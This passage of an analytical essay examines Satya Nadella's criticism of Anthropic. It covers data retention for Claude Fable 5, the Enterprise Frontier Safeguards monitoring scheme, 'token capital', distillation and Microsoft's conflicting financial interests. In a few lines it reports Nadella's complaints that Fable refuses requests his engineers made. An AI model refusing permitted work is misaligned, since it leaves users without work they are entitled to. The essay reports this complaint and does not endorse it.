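TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the storage rule. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that the ban was temporary and that Microsoft feared sensitive information could be exposed in Anthropic's systems.

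Microsoft told customers about the storage and left them to decide, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. It also builds models that compete with Claude, so its engineers' prompts could contain plans of particular interest to Anthropic. Hospitals and banks have secrets too, but those would seldom help Anthropic improve Claude.

The ban suggests that Nadella's worry was sincere. Microsoft presumably made a sacrifice by denying its engineers Anthropic's best public model a month before he published the essay. But Microsoft already had reasons to reduce its staff's use of Claude. Fortune (2026) had reported in May, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code and moving engineers to a GitHub Copilot tool. Claude Code had become so popular among employees that the scale of use was a problem.

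### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it offered customers an alternative to its storage rule. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

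Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to design the safeguards. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, had found the storage rule hard to work with. A bank may have to tell its clients about every outside company that holds their data and change its contracts, and the law may restrict who can read privileged or non-public material. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will", though an employee's click on a feedback button seems to count as permission.

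*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the change as a reversal after pushback from businesses. Anthropic also had a competitor to match, since OpenAI had announced a similar system a month earlier. The headline overstates the change, however. The Stack reported that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can do so in their own cloud.

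In November, 30-day data retention was still the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The new safeguards were due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. Until then, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention for their own internal applications, an offer it reserved the right to withdraw. Customers who took it still had to accept the classifiers that check each request as it arrives. Neither the safeguards nor the offer would have helped with the refusals Nadella complained about to his engineers.

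The new system resembles the "trust boundary" Nadella had asked for in July, a line that no exhaust crosses without the company's consent. The customer holds the records, though prompts still go to the model and Anthropic's software still examines them. Microsoft may profit a little, since Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and customers who choose Azure pay Microsoft for storage.

### Token capital

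Besides contracts and storage rules, Nadella wants companies to build up "token capital", meaning AI capability of their own. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* reports that he discussed token capital alongside human capital, the skill of a company's people, in a June essay. The term comes from the tokens that language models process and customers pay for.

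In a June interview with Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, Nadella said token capital is "not a bunch of API calls" but includes a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a model. An insurer would have capital in this sense if it trained a small model on its own claims records and kept the weights, but not if it sent every question to Claude.

He had the same thing in mind when he told the Copilot engineers that there can't be only two companies with token capital. Tolomia quotes his reason as "It makes no economic sense." He had explained more fully to Stratechery that if the world is going to have as many firms as it has today, each needs something of its own that rivals can't rent. He expects part of that to be AI trained on what the firm knows.

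Nadella's remark about "only two companies" works better as a warning about where the money and the learning might end up. As a description of the market in 2026, it would have been an exaggeration. Google had its own leading models, and Microsoft had announced seven models in June. Anyone could download and adapt an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Vercel, which routes requests to many AI providers, told Nolan that open models accounted for 29% of its traffic.

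His essay recommends several steps, which the insurer could take as follows.

**Private evaluations.** The insurer collects, say, 500 old claims with the decisions its best assessors made, then tests every model on them. The collection defines what the insurer considers good work, and Nadella told Stratechery that such tests may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. They don't remove the leak entirely, because the insurer has to send Claude the claims to test it, although it can keep the correct decisions to itself.

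**Company-owned training.** The insurer sets up a practice environment in its own cloud account, where a model works through claims and gets a score for each. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. Nadella calls this "hill-climbing", because the model keeps moving towards a better result. The insurer needs a model whose weights it can change, which rules out the ordinary version of Claude. Anthropic's restrictions on distillation would also apply if the insurer wanted to use Claude's answers to train that model.

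**Interchangeable models.** The insurer puts a layer of software between its staff and the models so that it can switch models when a supplier raises prices or disappears. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June showed why a company might want this. Switching can also save money. Nadella told Stratechery about a demonstration for Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, in which a model labelled "5B" produced the same result as one labelled "500B". The labels presumably refer to billions of parameters, which would make the cheaper model about a hundredth of the size.

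A large insurer could do all this. PPC Land observed that Nadella didn't explain how a smaller company without the engineers would manage it. A firm of 20 people would probably have to choose between renting from an AI lab and renting from a cloud company that has packaged the tools.

### What Microsoft sells and owns

Microsoft is one of those cloud companies, and its platform hosts customers' data, runs the training and lets them switch between thousands of models. In June Nadella described his plan to Stratechery as a shared system on which every customer would have its own "hill-climbing machine". When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether the deepest customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own models, known as MAI, Nadella said that was correct.

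So nearly all of the essay's advice leads to Microsoft's products. But Microsoft also has money in the companies whose power Nadella wants to limit. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger, at roughly 27% of the company, and was worth about $135 billion after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Javaid Sofi, who gives these figures in an analysis for the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, also puts Azure's revenue at more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year.

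| Microsoft's interest | Size | Likely effect if companies follow Nadella's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Azure cloud services | Over $75 billion in annual revenue | Gain, from more data storage and training |
| Foundry | More than 11,000 models | Gain, from more switching between models |
| Its own MAI models | Seven announced in June 2026 | Gain, as an alternative to the leading labs |
| Stake in OpenAI | About 27% | Loss, if models become cheaper |
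| Stake in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Loss, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's Azure pledge | $30 billion | Little change, unless Anthropic's sales suffer |

The last column is a judgement, not a forecast, and the amounts aren't comparable because some are yearly sales and others are one-off investments. The column still shows that Nadella was partly arguing against his own investments. This seems to bother him less than one might expect. When Thompson asked Nadella about the conflict between his roles as operator and investor, he answered that Microsoft is an operating company and "investment is just more of an accident".

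He also expects the labs to depend less on Microsoft. He told Thompson that Anthropic and OpenAI would build their own data centres over time, while still using other companies' clouds. He also said he had not wanted to allocate all of Microsoft's computing power to one customer. Under an agreement announced in April 2026, OpenAI may now sell through other clouds, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive.

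Microsoft depends on Anthropic most visibly in Copilot Cowork, its workplace assistant. Nadella told Thompson that the version he was using already ran mostly on OpenAI's models, and that customers would be able to choose. Thompson noted that he could find no documentation of this, and Microsoft's pages still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models. Nadella may have been describing an internal version or a plan.

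The arrangement with Anthropic is also in some tension with the essay over customers' data. Microsoft 365 Copilot offers Claude models too, and Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, found that Microsoft's data protections apply to them but that data still leaves Azure. These models are generally on by default for commercial customers, so companies that want to follow Nadella's advice about consent might start by checking that setting.

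Microsoft kept buying from Anthropic after Nadella criticised the company, and added Fable 5.2 to Copilot in November. This is consistent with his view that customers should have a choice of models, and suggests he thought Fable was worth selling despite its refusals.

### How Microsoft distils from OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI lets it distil from OpenAI's models, so it avoids a restriction that its customers face. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft does this with "reverse knowledge distillation", followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

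He probably meant a method that reverses the usual measure of disagreement between teacher and student. Ordinary distillation reduces KL(p ‖ q), where p is the teacher's probability for each option and q is the student's. The reverse method reduces

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The reverse measure weights each disagreement by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the teacher gives the second a probability of 0.001 while the student gives it 0.1. The ordinary measure is 0.10 and the reverse measure is 0.37. The reverse measure therefore penalizes the student more for giving a much higher probability to a word that the teacher rates as very unlikely. It suits a small model, which can't copy everything a large one has learned and does better to concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers.

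This method normally requires the teacher's probabilities for words the student has chosen. Microsoft can get these under the same agreement, and Nadella said the partnership runs until 2032. Claude customers ordinarily see only the finished text. Microsoft therefore has permission to distil and much better material than other companies could get, even if every lab dropped its contractual ban.

This advantage makes Nadella's complaint about distillation terms less self-serving than his advice about clouds. Microsoft already has what he wants other firms to have, and its privileged access would be worth less if every business could freely distil from OpenAI. However, Microsoft would probably sell some of those businesses the computing power to do so.

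### Allies and critics

Nadella borrowed the line about owning the means of production from Alex Karp, who had made much the same case on television earlier in July. Karp said that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors, and that the labs were extracting what made those businesses valuable while charging high prices for tools that often disappointed. His company, Palantir, then published a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said on his podcast that Karp was "exactly right" and described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly.

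Nolan, who reported these reactions, remarked that Nadella was being a bit self-serving and that Karp's argument was good for Karp's business too. Palantir sells software, also called Foundry, that lets companies use any AI model without exposing what they know. Nadella and Karp sell the same kind of solution to the problem they describe, so their agreement adds little evidence that the problem is common. Sacks's agreement adds little more, because he was endorsing Karp's opinion rather than reporting a separate finding.

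The Next Web went further, saying in its headline that Microsoft had "helped build the trap". Its article cited a 2024 survey in which roughly half of the data chiefs surveyed had paused or limited Copilot over fears about what it could reach in their companies' email, files and chats. The Next Web still thought Nadella's core point held, apart from the sales pitch. EMARKETER similarly described his remarks on Fable as a keen assessment that conveniently favoured Microsoft.

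Sofi's analysis is the most useful of the criticisms because it explains how Microsoft would benefit. Sofi was responding to Nadella's June essay, which made the same recommendation about switching models. Complements are products that customers buy together, such as cars and fuel. When one gets cheaper, people will pay more for the other. AI models and cloud computing are complements, so if companies treat models as interchangeable, the labs have to compete on price and the cloud provider can keep more of what customers spend.

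Microsoft has profited from price competition among other companies before. It licensed its MS-DOS operating system to every computer maker that wanted it. The makers undercut one another until their machines became cheap and interchangeable, while Microsoft kept control of the software they all needed.

Sofi agrees that companies should avoid depending on one model, but he thinks the essay leaves out the risk that they may end up depending on one cloud instead. The more data and tools the insurer puts on Azure, the more it would have to rebuild to leave. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, software licences and fees for moving data keep customers with their existing cloud providers. Sofi therefore wants companies to be able to move the whole system, not just swap the model inside it. The European Union's Data Act goes some way towards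 this by banning cloud providers from charging customers to take their data out from January 2027.

Microsoft trains models and sells assistants, so a company that moved its know-how from Anthropic to Azure would still be trusting an AI developer's promises. Any worthwhile trust boundary would need to protect the company's data from Microsoft too. Nadella could answer that a cloud provider doesn't learn from its customers' data in the way he fears a lab might, which would be a fair distinction if Microsoft only stored the data.

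### What self-interest shows

*Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that buyers ask which parts of Nadella's argument "survive when the messenger changes". That is a good test, and some parts of the argument hold up better than others.

Anthropic's contract with a business customer determines whether it may train on that customer's corrections. Anyone can read the contract, and what it allows doesn't depend on Microsoft's interests or on who raises the question. Those interests also don't make it bad advice to keep private tests or a second supplier, since the insurer can work out for itself what it would lose if Claude became unavailable.

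Nadella's interests matter more where readers have to take his word, as with his unmeasured claim that economic value is moving towards the owners of AI systems. As the head of Microsoft, he may know things that outsiders don't. But he would also have a reason to make this claim even if it were only slightly true, so his word is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

Knowing what someone stands to gain can also help readers notice what they may have left out. A person who sells cloud computing is unlikely to dwell on how hard it is to leave a cloud provider, and Nadella didn't dwell on it. Sofi noticed the omission by asking who would earn the money if everybody took his advice.

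The same caution applies to Anthropic, which says it stores Fable 5 conversations for safety and not for training. It would have a commercial reason to say so even if that were false. In its favour, Anthropic wrote the ban on training into its contracts and then designed a system in which customers hold the data themselves. It would have had little reason to design that system if it secretly wanted the data.
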